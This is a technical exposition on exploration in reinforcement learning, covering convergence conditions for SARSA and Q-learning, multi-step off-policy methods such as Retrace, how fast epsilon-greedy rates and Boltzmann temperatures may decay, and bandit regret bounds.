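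The theorem does not cover Boltzmann exploration at a fixed temperature, because its probabilities depend on the values themselves and not only on their order. Singh and colleagues conjecture that the result does not hold in that case, because related algorithms can have more than one end point.

They also find the case of persistent exploration "somewhat self-contradictory". The usual reason to keep exploring is to stay adaptable, but the theorem requires step sizes that shrink to zero, so in the limit the agent still makes exploratory moves but learns nothing from them.

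### When the best action depends on how much one explores

Ranking actions by Q̄ can differ from ranking them by Q*. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a deterministic MDP that has three states, two actions (l and r), and a discount factor of 0.9. Without exploration, the better action from state y is r, with a value of 75.8 against 74.9 for l. (The paper's text prints r for both values, but the figure caption makes clear which is which.) In state z, r is a bad choice, and an agent that never explores avoids it. If half of all actions are exploratory, the agent sometimes takes r in z, and the better action from y becomes l, with a value of 58.8 against 58.6 for r.

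The reversal has only a small effect here. Choosing the wrong action at y lowers the value by 0.2, while the exploration itself has lowered the value of the best choice by 17. Singh and colleagues say the difference can be larger in other environments. Cliff walking, an example from Sutton and Barto's textbook, is one of them.

In cliff walking, an agent crosses a grid from one bottom corner to the other, with a cliff along the bottom edge between them. *Reinforcement Learning and Video Games* (2019) gives the rewards as −1 for an ordinary step and −100 for stepping into the cliff. In the textbook version, stepping into the cliff also sends the agent back to the start. The textbook grid has four rows and twelve columns, so the shortest route, directly above the ten cliff cells, takes 13 steps, and the route along the top row takes 17.

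With ε = 0.1 and four possible moves, an agent walking along the edge has a 2.5 per cent chance of stepping off at each of the ten cells. Ignoring its other random moves, it falls on about 22 per cent of attempted crossings, or about 0.29 times for every successful one. The edge route therefore saves four steps but loses about 29 points to falls. Q-learning still learns this route, which is correct for an agent that will make no more random moves, while SARSA learns to keep away from the edge. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) shows the same difference in a simulation with ε = 0.3.

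Both algorithms reach the shortest route if ε decreases, but SARSA does so late. At low exploration rates, an agent on the edge route falls about 2.5ε times per crossing and so loses about 250ε points. The route one row above takes two extra steps but has almost no falls. By this rough count, the edge route is better only when ε is below 0.8 per cent. A SARSA agent whose exploration rate stops decreasing at 1 per cent, a floor that a practitioner might reasonably choose, would never adopt the shortest route however long it trained.

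### Defect or advantage?

SARSA's caution is a defect if the agent will act greedily after training and only the final policy matters. With a fixed ε, SARSA learns values that account for exploratory slips, so the agent takes the long way round even when it is no longer in danger of slipping. If the agent will go on exploring, or if falls during training cost real money, Q-learning's values are the wrong ones to use, because they are for a greedy policy that the agent doesn't follow.

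Shani, Efroni and Mannor (2018), in *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited*, argue for treating caution as a goal. They look for the policy that performs best when a fixed random policy takes over with probability ε at each step. For epsilon-greedy exploration, this is the same policy that SARSA finds. They prove that an agent that has learned this policy never does worse by exploring less, so an agent that learned the safe route at ε = 0.1 can switch exploration off without doing worse. On the cliff, it won't fall, but it will take 17 steps instead of the optimal 13.

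This doesn't hold for every kind of exploration. Agents with continuous actions, such as motor torques, often explore by adding Gaussian noise to the chosen action. Shani and colleagues show that in some MDPs, a policy learned under such noise performs worse when the noise is reduced.

They also give a bound on how far the exploring agent falls short of optimal when its value estimates are wrong by up to δ:

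εL/(1 − γ) + 2(1 − ε)γδ/(1 − γ)

L is the most return that a single random action can lose, in any state, if all later actions are optimal. The left-hand term is the loss from exploring, which grows with ε. The right-hand term is the loss from wrong estimates, which shrinks as ε grows because a random action doesn't depend on the estimates. Exploring helps more than it hurts only if L is less than 2γδ. With γ = 0.9 and estimates accurate to 0.01, a random action would have to lose less than 0.018, but near a cliff it loses over a thousand times as much. The argument from robustness is therefore weak when the table is accurate and the environment is dangerous, and stronger when the estimates are poor and single mistakes do little harm. In tests on Atari games and simulated robots, where the estimates come from neural networks, Shani and colleagues' modified algorithms outperformed the standard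 ones.

An off-policy agent can also learn caution. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) tests an off-policy method called G-learning, whose target starts close to an average over random actions and moves towards the maximum as data accumulates. On a cliff-walking task with ε = 0.1, G-learning avoided the cliff better than Expected SARSA early in training, and it converged to the correct values faster than either Expected SARSA or Q-learning. This suggests that the agent's caution comes from a target that accounts for possible slips. SARSA's target does this automatically, but a designer can also build such a target and reduce its caution on a separate schedule from exploration.

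### Learning from more than one step

All the theorems so far concern one-step updates, which pass information back slowly. In a corridor of ten cells with a reward at the end, an agent that updates as it walks needs ten runs to change the first cell's estimate. Multi-step methods also use each new result to correct the estimates for earlier state-action pairs in the same run, with a weight that is multiplied by λ, a number between 0 and 1, for every step back. Singh and colleagues left open whether these methods converge, and remarked that their own results did not seem to extend naturally to the multi-step case.

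Exploration causes trouble even for off-policy learning when updates span several steps. Suppose the agent makes a good move, then explores and falls off the cliff. The fall is evidence about the exploratory move, but a plain multi-step update would also lower the estimated value of the good move before it. Watkins's Q(λ) (1989) avoids this by not passing results back across an exploratory action. *Safe and efficient off-policy reinforcement learning* (Munos, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2016) gave the first proof that Q(λ) converges, as a by-product of a more general algorithm, Retrace.

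Retrace distinguishes the behaviour policy μ, which picks the agent's actions, from a target policy π, whose value the update estimates. Each action that a result passes on its way back multiplies its weight by

c = λ min(1, π(a | s) / μ(a | s))

in addition to the usual discounting. An action that the target policy would take at least as often as the behaviour policy gives the full factor λ. An action that the target policy would rarely take gives a small factor, and one it would never take gives zero. If the target policy is greedy and the behaviour is epsilon-greedy, the factor is λ after a greedy action and 0 after any other, which is Watkins's Q(λ).

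For exact expected updates, Munos and colleagues prove that

‖Q_{k+1} − Q*‖ ≤ γ ‖Q_k − Q*‖ + d_k ‖Q_k‖

where d_k measures how far the kth target policy is from greedy. This has the same shape as the SARSA argument, a contraction plus a correction that must vanish. But the correction now depends on the target policy, which exists only inside the update rule. The agent's own behaviour can stay exploratory, and for an epsilon-greedy agent Munos and colleagues state explicitly that ε need not go to zero.

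They correctly describe this as convergence without the GLIE assumption, but the only requirement on behaviour it removes is greediness in the limit. The theorem for learning from samples still requires visits to every state-action pair, and its formal condition sets a positive lower bound on the expected number of visits in each run. A fixed ε can satisfy this condition, but an on-policy agent whose exploration fades can't unless its runs grow longer to compensate, because its visits to non-greedy actions become too rare. The theorem as stated therefore doesn't settle the on-policy case that the 2000 paper left open.

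The theorem also requires the target policies to be "increasingly greedy", meaning that each is at least as greedy as the last when judged by the new estimates. The two policies must also satisfy a technical condition, which epsilon-greedy behaviour does, and the result for exact updates needs a suitably pessimistic starting table. *Improving the Efficiency of Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning by Accounting for Past Decisions* (2021) shows that exact updates need neither the pessimistic start nor steadily increasing greediness. The target policy may stay non-greedy for any length of time, provided it eventually becomes greedy. The paper also describes removing the need for infinite exploration, but this applies to exact updates, which correct every entry of the table at once. An agent learning from samples must still visit the pairs whose values it is learning.

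*Trajectory-Aware Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Daley, White and colleagues, 2023) examines how much of a run Retrace discards. In its tightrope example, the agent must choose the right one of two actions at every step to collect a reward at the end. Suppose the agent chooses at random, while the target policy takes its greedy action with probability 0.9. Suppose also that the agent succeeds over ten steps, and the greedy action is wrong at one of them. With λ = 1, Retrace's weight falls to 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 at that step and can never recover, although the target policy favours the agent's actions at the other nine. Recursive Retrace, a variant that Munos and colleagues had suggested, caps the running product instead of each factor. Its weight also drops to 0.2, but then grows by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 per step and is back at 1 after three more steps.

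Daley and colleagues prove that Recursive Retrace converges to Q*, again for exact updates. Their condition for estimating a fixed policy's values is that each step multiplies the weight by at most the ratio π/μ for the action taken there. Practitioners had used various forms of a method that looks almost the same but caps the whole product only at the end. That method can break the condition, and Daley and colleagues give an example in which it diverges.

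Peng's Q(λ), an older method that doesn't cut its weights, often learns faster than Watkins's Q(λ). *Revisiting Peng's Q(λ) for Modern Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that the method converges to an optimal policy if the behaviour policy slowly follows the greedy one. Peng's Q(λ) learns from exploratory actions without correcting for them, so its agent, like SARSA's, must eventually become greedy.

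## How fast may epsilon-greedy exploration fade?

A GLIE learning policy must let its exploration rate fall to zero and still try every action infinitely often, which limits how fast epsilon can fall under an epsilon-greedy policy. The limit is easy to find for a single state. In a larger MDP, it depends on whether epsilon decreases with the number of visits to each state or with the agent's total number of steps.

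### When small probabilities add up

Suppose an agent keeps returning to a state and takes a certain action there with probability p₁ on the first visit, p₂ on the second, and so on. If the choices are independent, the probability that it never takes the action is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)⋯. When every factor is above zero, this product is zero exactly when p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + ⋯ is infinite. The same is true if the count starts at any later visit. So, by what is known as the Borel–Cantelli lemma, with probability 1 the agent takes the action infinitely often if the sum is infinite and only finitely many times if it is finite.

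A learning agent's choices are not independent, because each one changes the estimates and so may change the probabilities at the next visit. Singh and colleagues therefore use an extended version of the lemma, in which each p is conditional on everything that has happened so far. It gives the same conclusion, that with probability one the agent takes the action infinitely often exactly when the probabilities sum to infinity.

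Let ε = c/n(s), where n(s) is the number of visits to state s so far and c is between 0 and 1. With m actions, each action has a probability of at least c/(m n(s)) at every visit. Over infinitely many visits, these lower bounds have an infinite sum because the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. The agent therefore takes every action infinitely often in every state that it visits infinitely often. In a communicating MDP that means every state, so every n(s) grows without limit and every exploration rate falls to zero, which satisfies both conditions of GLIE. Singh and colleagues state the result for c below 1, but the argument also works for a larger c if the rate is capped at 1.

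With ε = 1/n(s)² the agent still becomes greedy, but it may stop exploring. Take two actions, and suppose the same one stays greedy throughout. The agent picks the other with probability 1/2 at the first visit, 1/8 at the second and 1/18 at the third. The probability that it never does so is

(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/8)(1 − 1/18)… = sin(π/√2) / (π/√2) ≈ 0.36

Under this schedule, the agent tries the non-greedy action an average of 0.82 times in total, even though the exploration rate is above zero at every visit. A positive rate is therefore not enough to keep the agent exploring forever. A schedule of the form 1/n(s)^p keeps exploration going forever if and only if p is at most 1.

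### One clock for all states

Many programs keep a single counter for the whole task, such as the number of steps so far or the number of episodes (runs from a starting state to an end). *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (Sasikumar, 2017) gives ε proportional to 1/t, where t is the time step, as a common way to satisfy GLIE in small, finite MDPs. This schedule satisfies GLIE in a bandit, where every step visits the only state, but it can fail when there are more states.

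In a chain with a start state and d further states, the action "forward" moves the agent one state along, and "back" returns it to the start. Taking "back" at the start gives a small reward, and reaching the far end gives a large one. Until the agent has found the large reward, it has only been rewarded for going back, so "back" is the greedy action in every state. To reach the end, the agent must pick "forward" d times in a row, each time with probability ε/2.

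On a global clock, ε hardly changes during those d steps, so an attempt that begins at step t succeeds with probability of about (ε/2)^d. The agent is certain to reach the end only if these probabilities sum to infinity. If ε = t^(−a), the probabilities shrink like t^(−ad), and their sum is infinite only when a is at most 1/d. With two forward moves, ε can fall no faster than 1/√t, and with ten, no faster than t^(−0.1). A rate of c/t is too fast for any d of two or more.

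The failure is not a rare accident. With ε = 1/t and d = 2, the expected number of arrivals at the far end is at most

1/4 × [ 1/(1×2) + 1/(2×3) + 1/(3×4) + … ] = 1/4

At least three runs in four therefore never find the large reward, however long they last. With d = 3 the bound is 1/32. The agent reaches the middle state of the shorter chain infinitely often, but its visits are so far apart that the values of 1/t at those times have a finite sum, so after some point it turns back on every visit.

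Al Marjani, Garivier and Proutiere (2021), in *Navigating to the Best Policy in Markov Decision Processes*, prove results in both directions. Unlike Q-learning, their algorithm builds a model of the MDP and tries to identify the best policy in as few steps as possible. It also mixes in uniformly random actions at a rate ε that decreases over time, so the question of how fast ε may fall still arises. Take the shortest route between each pair of states, and let k be the number of steps in the longest of these routes. Any decreasing schedule that stays at or above t^(−1/(k+1)) makes the agent try every action in every state infinitely often. On the chain, k equals d. The exponent uses 1/(d + 1) instead of 1/d because the agent needs d exploratory moves to reach the far end and one more to try a non-greedy action there.

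Their counterexample is a variant of RiverSwim, a standard test problem in which the agent must move along a row of S states. Two identical "left" actions return it to the first state, where they give a reward of 0.01. Going right in the last state gives 0.02 on average, so a patient agent should always go right. But an agent that initially underestimates the last state may concentrate on comparing the two left actions. If its exploration rate falls as t^(−a) with a above 1/(S − 1), it has a positive probability of visiting the last state only finitely often.

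A schedule that is safe for any communicating MDP is therefore very slow. A designer who knows only the number of states, S, has to allow for paths of up to k = S − 1 steps between states, which gives ε = t^(−1/S). With ten states, ε is still 0.5 after about a thousand steps and reaches 0.1 only after ten billion. If the designer knew that two steps were always enough to get from any state to any other, ε could fall as t^(−1/3) and reach 0.1 after a thousand steps. Simulated annealing, a random search that becomes less random as its "temperature" falls, has a comparable limit on how fast the temperature may fall, which depends on the depth of the barriers the search must cross.

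Counting episodes instead of steps doesn't help, since the agent can already return easily to the start of the chain. *On the convergence of projective-simulation-based reinforcement learning in Markov decision processes* (Boyajian, Clausen and colleagues, 2020) does the calculation for projective simulation, a learning model that physicists developed. In the worst case, the agent has to pass through all N non-terminal states in one particular order, so the paper's lower bound on the chance of trying a given action during an episode contains the smallest action probability raised to the power N. The sum of these bounds over episodes stays infinite only if that smallest probability falls no faster than the episode number to the power −1/N.

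Epsilon can safely decay with the total step count t, rather than with the number of visits to each state, in tasks where the agent can't avoid any state. Al Marjani and colleagues consider ergodic MDPs, in which every policy keeps returning to every state. Each state then receives at least a fixed share of the steps, so its visit count and t differ by no more than a constant factor. They allow epsilon to decay as t^(−a) for any a below 1, and by the Borel–Cantelli argument c/t works as well.

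### Separate counters, and how long they take

The schedule c/n(s) passes the test on a chain of any length. A state the agent has rarely visited has a low count n(s) and so a high exploration rate, even if the agent first reaches it after a billion steps. If c is close to 1, the agent chooses its action almost uniformly at random on the first visit.

The guarantee does not bound the time required, however. After n visits to the start, the agent has moved forward about (c/2) ln n times. With c close to 1, ten forward moves take on the order of e²⁰ visits, which is several hundred million. Each further state adds another logarithm, so visits to the state two moves from the start grow like ½ ln(½ ln n). Ten visits to that state require on the order of e²⁰ visits to the state before it, and the number of visits to the start needed for that has hundreds of millions of digits.

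A lucky agent gets through much sooner, because it goes forward on half of its first visits to a new state. But in about 19 per cent of runs, the agent turns back on each of its first nine visits to the second state, and it typically has to pass through the start hundreds of millions of times before its tenth. Such an agent satisfies every condition of the convergence theorems, but an observer would think it was completely stuck.

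Slower decay helps a great deal. With ε = 1/√n(s), n visits to a state give about √n forward moves, so ten visits to the second state take about 100 visits to the start. Ten visits to the third state take about 10,000, and ten to the fourth about 100 million. With a constant rate of 0.1, the numbers are 200, 4,000 and 80,000. The constant rate needs fewer visits on long chains, but the number still grows exponentially, by a factor of 20 for each extra state.

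*Success Probability of Exploration* (2016) traces this kind of result to Whitehead, who proved in 1991 that in certain tasks epsilon-greedy Q-learning needs a number of observations exponential in the length of the optimal route. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives the modern version, known as a combination lock. Every episode starts at the beginning of a chain. At each step, one of two actions advances the agent and the other rules out a reward for that episode. The agent earns a reward only after H correct actions in a row. Epsilon-greedy exploration then takes on the order of 2^H episodes to earn any reward, or about a million for H = 20 and a trillion for H = 40.

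Partial successes don't speed this up. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) points out that if all estimates start at zero, they stay there until the agent first completes the whole sequence by chance. An agent that gets nineteen of twenty actions right learns no more than one that fails at the first. An optimistic agent avoids the exponential wait because it systematically prefers actions whose outcomes it doesn't yet know.

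### Exploring for a whole episode

Part of the difficulty comes from deciding anew at every step whether to explore. If the agent instead decides once, at the start of each episode, whether to act randomly until the episode ends, its probability of crossing the chain in that episode is at least ε/2^d, compared with (ε/2)^d before. With ε = 0.1 and d = 10, that is about one episode in 10,000 instead of one in ten trillion. Because the exploration rate is no longer raised to the power d, a rate of c/k in the kth episode fades slowly enough for a chain of any length. The factor 2^d remains because the agent must still pick the right action at random at each of the d steps.

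*Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also replaces random exploration with directed exploration. With a fading probability, its agent runs UCBVI, an optimistic exploration routine that steers towards poorly known state-action pairs. The paper proves a lower bound on the number of visits to each pair, proportional to the highest probability with which any policy could reach it. A pair many steps away therefore still gets many visits if some policy can reach it with high probability.

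*Towards instance-dependent regret optimality in Episodic MDPs with Posterior Sampling* (2026) replaces the coin with a check on visit counts. The agent must explore whenever the count for its least-visited pair is below a threshold that grows slowly with the number of episodes. If an exploratory episode misses the pair that triggered it, the agent must explore again in the next one. Repeated misses waste episodes, but the rule responds to bad luck with more exploration, whereas a fading coin follows the same schedule whether or not earlier exploration worked. The threshold grows more slowly than the logarithm of the episode number, while the algorithm's total exploration should grow like that logarithm, so the forced episodes should eventually disappear.

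### When exploration and step sizes share a clock

The convergence theorems for Q-learning and SARSA require the step sizes to sum to infinity over each state-action pair's own updates. Even if the agent tries an action infinitely often, this condition fails if the step sizes at those updates shrink too quickly. A designer who sets both the exploration rate and the step size by the global time step can violate it without noticing.

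Return to a single state with two actions, and let both the exploration rate and the step size at step t be 1/t. The agent picks the non-greedy action with probability 1/(2t). These probabilities have an infinite sum, so it does so infinitely often. But the expected sum of the step sizes it uses on those occasions is

Σ 1/(2t) × 1/t = π²/12 ≈ 0.82

The actual sum is therefore finite with probability one, and the estimate never loses all trace of its earlier value.

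In the two-armed problem, this can make the agent prefer the worse arm forever. Suppose arm A always pays 0.5, and unlucky early pulls have lowered the estimate for arm B, the better arm, to 0.3. The agent now pulls B only when it explores, and on average each exploratory pull of B comes about 7.4 times as late as the one before. If these pulls fall at steps 7, 55, 403, 2,981 and so on, the step sizes are about 0.14, 0.018, 0.0025 and 0.0003. Together, the pulls move the estimate only 16 per cent of the way towards what they pay. Even if every one of them paid 1, the estimate would end at about 0.41, so the agent would still prefer A despite sampling B infinitely often.

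A separate step-size counter for each pair solves the problem. If the step size is 1/n(s, a), where n(s, a) counts the updates of that pair, the step sizes sum to infinity whenever the pair is tried infinitely often. If all pairs share a single clock t, both the step sizes and the exploration rate must decay more slowly. With step sizes t^(−ν) and exploration rate t^(−a), the non-greedy action's step sizes sum to infinity only if ν + a ≤ 1. The greedy action gets nearly all the updates, so the condition on its squared step sizes requires ν > 1/2. The exploration rate must therefore fall more slowly than 1/√t, even in a bandit. For example, ν = 0.6 and a = 0.3 satisfy both conditions.

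### What a schedule costs

All these limits only bound how fast exploration may fade. Choosing how fast it should fade requires weighing the reward lost by exploring against the reward lost by acting on poor estimates, a tradeoff that is clearest in the bandit problem.

*Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) starts from the fact that a constant exploration rate makes regret grow linearly with the number of pulls. A lower constant rate reduces the loss but slows learning. Nanda and Chen observe the same trade-off in simulations of Q-learning, where smaller values of ε led to slower convergence but a better final policy. Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that regret must grow at least logarithmically, so a fading schedule can at best achieve logarithmic growth.

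Auer and colleagues prove that epsilon-greedy choice meets it with the schedule

ε = min(1, cK/(d²n))

at the nth pull, where K is the number of arms, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and d is now a number no larger than the gap between the best arm and the second best. For c above 5, the probability of pulling a given worse arm at the nth pull is at most about c/(d²n). Added up over time, that gives logarithmic regret.

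The gap matters because it determines how much data the agent needs. By the nth pull, the agent has explored each arm roughly (c/d²) ln n times. If an arm has been pulled x times and the true gap is g, the probability that its average is too high by at least g/2 is at most exp(−g²x/2), and the same bound applies to its being too low. Substituting (c/d²) ln n for x gives a bound of roughly n^(−cg²/(2d²)). With c = 5 and d = g, this is n^(−2.5), which soon becomes negligible. If the designer has overestimated the gap by a factor of five (d = 5g), it is n^(−0.1), and the argument then limits the regret only to roughly n^0.9.

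In the two-armed problem, setting d = 0.1 and c = 5 makes the first 1,000 pulls random and then sets epsilon to 1,000/n, though the theorem requires a slightly larger c. The table compares different schedules over the first million pulls.

| Exploration rate at the nth pull | Exploratory pulls of the arm that looks worse | Reward lost if that arm is A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| n^(−1/3) | 7,500 | 750 |
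| 1,000/n, at most 1 | 3,950 | 395 |
| 1/n | 7 | 0.7 |
| 1/n² | 0.8 | 0.08 |

The last two schedules lose little only as long as the agent has ranked the arms correctly. If B looks worse, seven pulls are far too few to correct the mistake, since an average of seven payouts has a standard deviation of 0.19, almost twice the gap between the arms. An agent that stays on A for the whole million pulls loses 100,000. Both 1/n and 1,000/n satisfy GLIE and lead to a logarithmic amount of exploration, so the difference between their results comes from the constant, which the convergence theorems don't specify.

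Auer and colleagues' experiments show how hard that constant is to choose. They ran several methods on seven problems with two or ten arms, for 100,000 pulls each. They gave the epsilon-greedy agent the true gap and tuned c separately for each problem. With this tuning, it was almost always the best method, except on two of the ten-armed problems. They attribute those exceptions to its uniform exploration, which tries hopeless arms as often as promising ones. But no single value of c worked reasonably well on all seven problems, and performance usually deteriorated quickly away from the best value. In practice a designer knows neither the gap nor the best c. The optimistic rule UCB1, from the same paper, achieves logarithmic regret without requiring knowledge of the gap.

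An epsilon-greedy agent that doesn't know the gap can use a slower schedule. *Convergence Guarantees for Deep Epsilon Greedy Policy Learning* (2021) studies rates of t^(−p) in contextual bandits and finds that its bound on the loss per step shrinks fastest at p = 1/3. Exploration loses about t^(−p) per step. After t steps, each action has on the order of t^(1−p) samples, so estimation errors add a loss of about t^(−(1−p)/2), up to a logarithmic factor. A larger p reduces the first loss and increases the second, and the two are equal at p = 1/3. The total loss over T steps then grows like T^(2/3). *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* gives the same rate for epsilon-greedy exploration in bandits, compared with √T for the best methods, and calls it suboptimal but still useful. In an MDP with a single clock, an agent exploring at rate t^(−1/3) would keep reaching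 the end of the chain only if the end were at most three forward moves away.

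## How should the temperature of Boltzmann exploration fall?

In Boltzmann exploration, the agent tries an action less often the lower its estimated value is. It chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β Q(s, a)), where β = 1/τ is the inverse temperature, so the odds between two actions are exp(β × the difference between their estimates). With β = 1, three actions with estimates of 5, 4 and 0 have probabilities of 73, 27 and 0.5 per cent. An epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 would pick the two lower actions equally often, each 3.3 per cent of the time.

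Other available actions do not affect these odds. If the best of the three actions disappears, a Boltzmann agent still prefers the second to the third by 55 to 1. For the epsilon-greedy agent, the odds were even and become 19 to 1. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, proves that with three or more actions, only the Boltzmann formula gives better actions higher probabilities and makes the odds between two actions depend only on the difference in their values. The odds of the first action against the third must equal the odds of the first against the second times the odds of the second against the third. The value differences add while the odds multiply, so the odds must be an exponential function of the difference. Ignoring the other actions is less attractive when actions overlap, because an action listed under two names gets full weight for each and the agent takes it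 too often.

To satisfy GLIE, β must grow without limit, but slowly enough that the agent never stops trying any action.

### A logarithmic limit

Singh and colleagues look for a β that gives every action a probability of at least c/n at the nth visit to a state, since these probabilities have an infinite sum. For action a, the requirement is

exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b)) ≥ c/n

Let Q_max be the highest estimate in the state and m the number of actions. No term in the sum exceeds exp(β Q_max), so the whole sum is at most m exp(β Q_max). It is therefore enough that

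n exp(β Q(s, a)) ≥ c m exp(β Q_max)

Dividing both sides by c m exp(β Q(s, a)) gives

n/(cm) ≥ exp(β [Q_max − Q(s, a)])

and taking logarithms gives

ln n − ln(cm) ≥ β [Q_max − Q(s, a)]

Choosing c = 1/m makes ln(cm) zero. The inequality has to hold for every action, and it is strictest for the one with the lowest estimate. Let C(s) be the difference between the highest and lowest estimates in the state. Then infinite exploration holds if

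β ≤ ln n(s) / C(s)

Bounded rewards keep C(s) bounded, so an agent that sets β equal to this limit also becomes greedy as its visits accumulate. (Simulated annealing has a cooling limit with the same logarithm.)

For example, suppose a state has two actions whose estimates differ by 2. At the 1,000th visit, β is 6.91/2, or about 3.45, and the agent picks the worse action with probability 1/(1 + exp(6.91)), or about 0.001.

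With two actions, this schedule always gives the worse one a probability of 1/(n + 1), however much their values differ. The agent therefore behaves like an epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 2/(n + 1). With more actions, the worst estimate affects how fast the probabilities of all the others fall, because an action whose estimate is g below the best has a weight of n^(−g/C(s)) relative to it. In the example with estimates of 5, 4 and 0, C(s) is 5, so the agent still takes the middle action 20 per cent of the time after 1,000 visits and 6 per cent after a million. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2017), in *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right*, point out that in bandits this schedule gives sublinear regret, but that for any small α there are problems where the regret grows at least as fast as T^(1−α). This happens, for example, when there is one terrible arm and the second-best arm has g/C(s)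 = α.

If two actions' estimated values repeatedly become nearly equal, the agent may keep choosing between them almost evenly, however large β is. This does not harm SARSA's convergence. An action whose estimated value is g below the best has probability at most exp(−βg), so it lowers the average target by at most γg exp(−βg), which never exceeds γ/(eβ). The correction in SARSA's convergence proof therefore vanishes as β grows, even where the policy does not become greedy.

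Unlike ε, β depends on the units of reward. Multiplying every reward by 100 also multiplies the differences between value estimates by 100, so β has to be 100 times smaller to give the same action probabilities. The schedule β = ln n(s), which leaves out C(s), guarantees that the agent tries every action infinitely often only if no difference exceeds 1. If a state has two actions whose estimates stay 2 apart, the agent takes the worse one with probability 1/(1 + n²) at the nth visit, which averages 1.08 times in total over infinitely many visits.

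C(s) also depends on estimates that are still changing, so the designer cannot write the schedule down in advance. An unlucky sample that doubles C(s), for example, halves β. A fixed upper bound on the differences would solve this, but it can keep β small for a long time. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, no two values differ by more than 10, so β = ln n(s)/10 is safe as long as the starting estimates lie in the same range. But after a million visits β is only 1.4, and the worse of two actions whose values differ by 0.1 is still chosen 47 per cent of the time.

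### Too fast or too slow

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' negative results apply to schedules that use the same β for every arm of a bandit and never lower it. Their example is the two-armed problem from the first section, except that arm B now gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 + g. Setting the gap g to 0.1 gives the original problem.

Suppose first that the estimates are already correct. The agent then pulls A with probability 1/(1 + exp(βg)). Logarithmic regret requires this probability to fall about as fast as 1/t, so β has to grow like ln(t)/g, or 10 ln t in the example.

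Now suppose instead that B's first pull pays nothing. Its average is then 0.5 below A's, and the agent pulls it again at step t with probability 1/(1 + exp(β/2)), which is roughly t^(−5) when β = 10 ln t. If the agent pulls each arm once and then follows this schedule, B's first pull fails in 40 per cent of runs, and in those runs the agent has less than a 1 per cent chance of ever pulling B again. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that any schedule with β above 2 ln t from the start has linear regret on some problem of this kind.

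At β = 2 ln t, the agent keeps returning to B after bad luck, but it is slow to drop A even when its estimates are right. It then pulls A with probability 1/(1 + t^0.2), which adds up to about 73,000 pulls and a loss of 7,300 over the first million steps. An epsilon-greedy agent with a constant ε of 0.1 loses 5,000 over the same steps.

No monotone schedule chosen without knowledge of the gap between the arms' mean rewards avoids both problems. If the inverse temperature β eventually stays above, for example, 3 ln t, the agent has a positive probability of abandoning the better arm forever. Otherwise, β is at most 3 ln t at infinitely many steps t. Since β never decreases, it was no higher at any step before t. If the gap is small enough, the agent has therefore pulled the worse arm far more often by step t than logarithmic regret allows.

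Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues give one schedule with logarithmic regret. It holds β at 1 for the first 16eK ln(T)/g² steps, where K is the number of arms and T the total number of steps, and then switches to ln(tg²)/g. They call it non-monotone, although as written it only rises. It relies on knowing both g and T, which an agent rarely does. In the example with a million steps, the agent chooses almost at random for the first 120,000, which adds about 5,700 to its regret. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues conclude that standard Boltzmann exploration is no better than epsilon-greedy at keeping regret low.

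The gap also matters in larger tasks. *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation* (Singh, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) gives regret bounds for Boltzmann Q-learning that are sublinear when the gap is large but nearly linear when it is small.

A shared temperature does much less harm when good arms are plentiful. In *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits*, Overman and Bayati (2026) study problems where the arms' success rates come from a distribution that puts enough probability near 1. They prove that with about √T arms, a logarithmic schedule has average regret of order √T up to logarithmic factors, which is close to the best possible. If the agent abandons a good arm, or picks an arm other than the one it rates highest, it probably still picks a good one.

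Their simulations show where this stops working. With 20 arms and 50,000 pulls, greedy choice lost 1,056 on average, annealed Boltzmann choice 604, and Thompson sampling 102. Thompson sampling draws a plausible value for each arm, given the data, and pulls the arm with the highest draw. With 400 arms and 5,000 pulls, Boltzmann choice lost slightly less than Thompson sampling, 398 against 444. Overman and Bayati suggest that this may help explain why some methods for training language models succeed without tracking uncertainty, if the model already produces correct answers reasonably often. They call this an analogy because their theorem covers only bandits.

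The temperature can also rise during training. Araújo, Figueiredo and Botto (2020), in *Single-partition adaptive Q-learning*, start with a low temperature, raise it gradually while performance fails to improve, and reset it after each improvement. Their algorithm also uses an optimism bonus and keeps the best policy found so far, so poor exploration can't erase earlier progress. On simulated oil-prospecting and ambulance-routing tasks, it matched or outperformed the algorithm it was based on, but they give no regret bound.

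### A temperature for each arm

The standard rule treats an average of 0 from one pull the same as an average of 0 from a thousand. The agent can follow this rule exactly by adding noise Z/β to each arm's average, drawing each Z independently from the standard Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, and pulling the arm with the highest total. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues account for the number of pulls in their variant, Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration, which replaces the shared factor 1/β with b/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has pulled that arm and b is a constant.

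Suppose b = 0.5, a natural value for rewards between 0 and 1, and that B has returned 0 on its only pull and A has returned 0.5 on each of 10,000 pulls. The noise on A is negligible, so the agent pulls B whenever 0.5 Z exceeds 0.5, which happens 31 per cent of the time. If B had averaged 0 over 100 pulls, Z would have to exceed 10, which has a probability of about 0.005 per cent. Early bad luck therefore no longer stops the agent from trying the better arm, though a long run of bad results still does.

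The regret of this method is at most of order K log²(T)/g, where g is the smallest gap, and at most of order √(KT) log K whatever the gaps are. The agent doesn't need to know g or T. The first bound is larger than the best possible rate by a factor of log T. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that the factor log K in the second bound is unavoidable for this algorithm. The agent needs a rough idea of how noisy the rewards are to set b. If it underestimates the noise, the bounds still hold, but with a constant that grows exponentially with the true variance.

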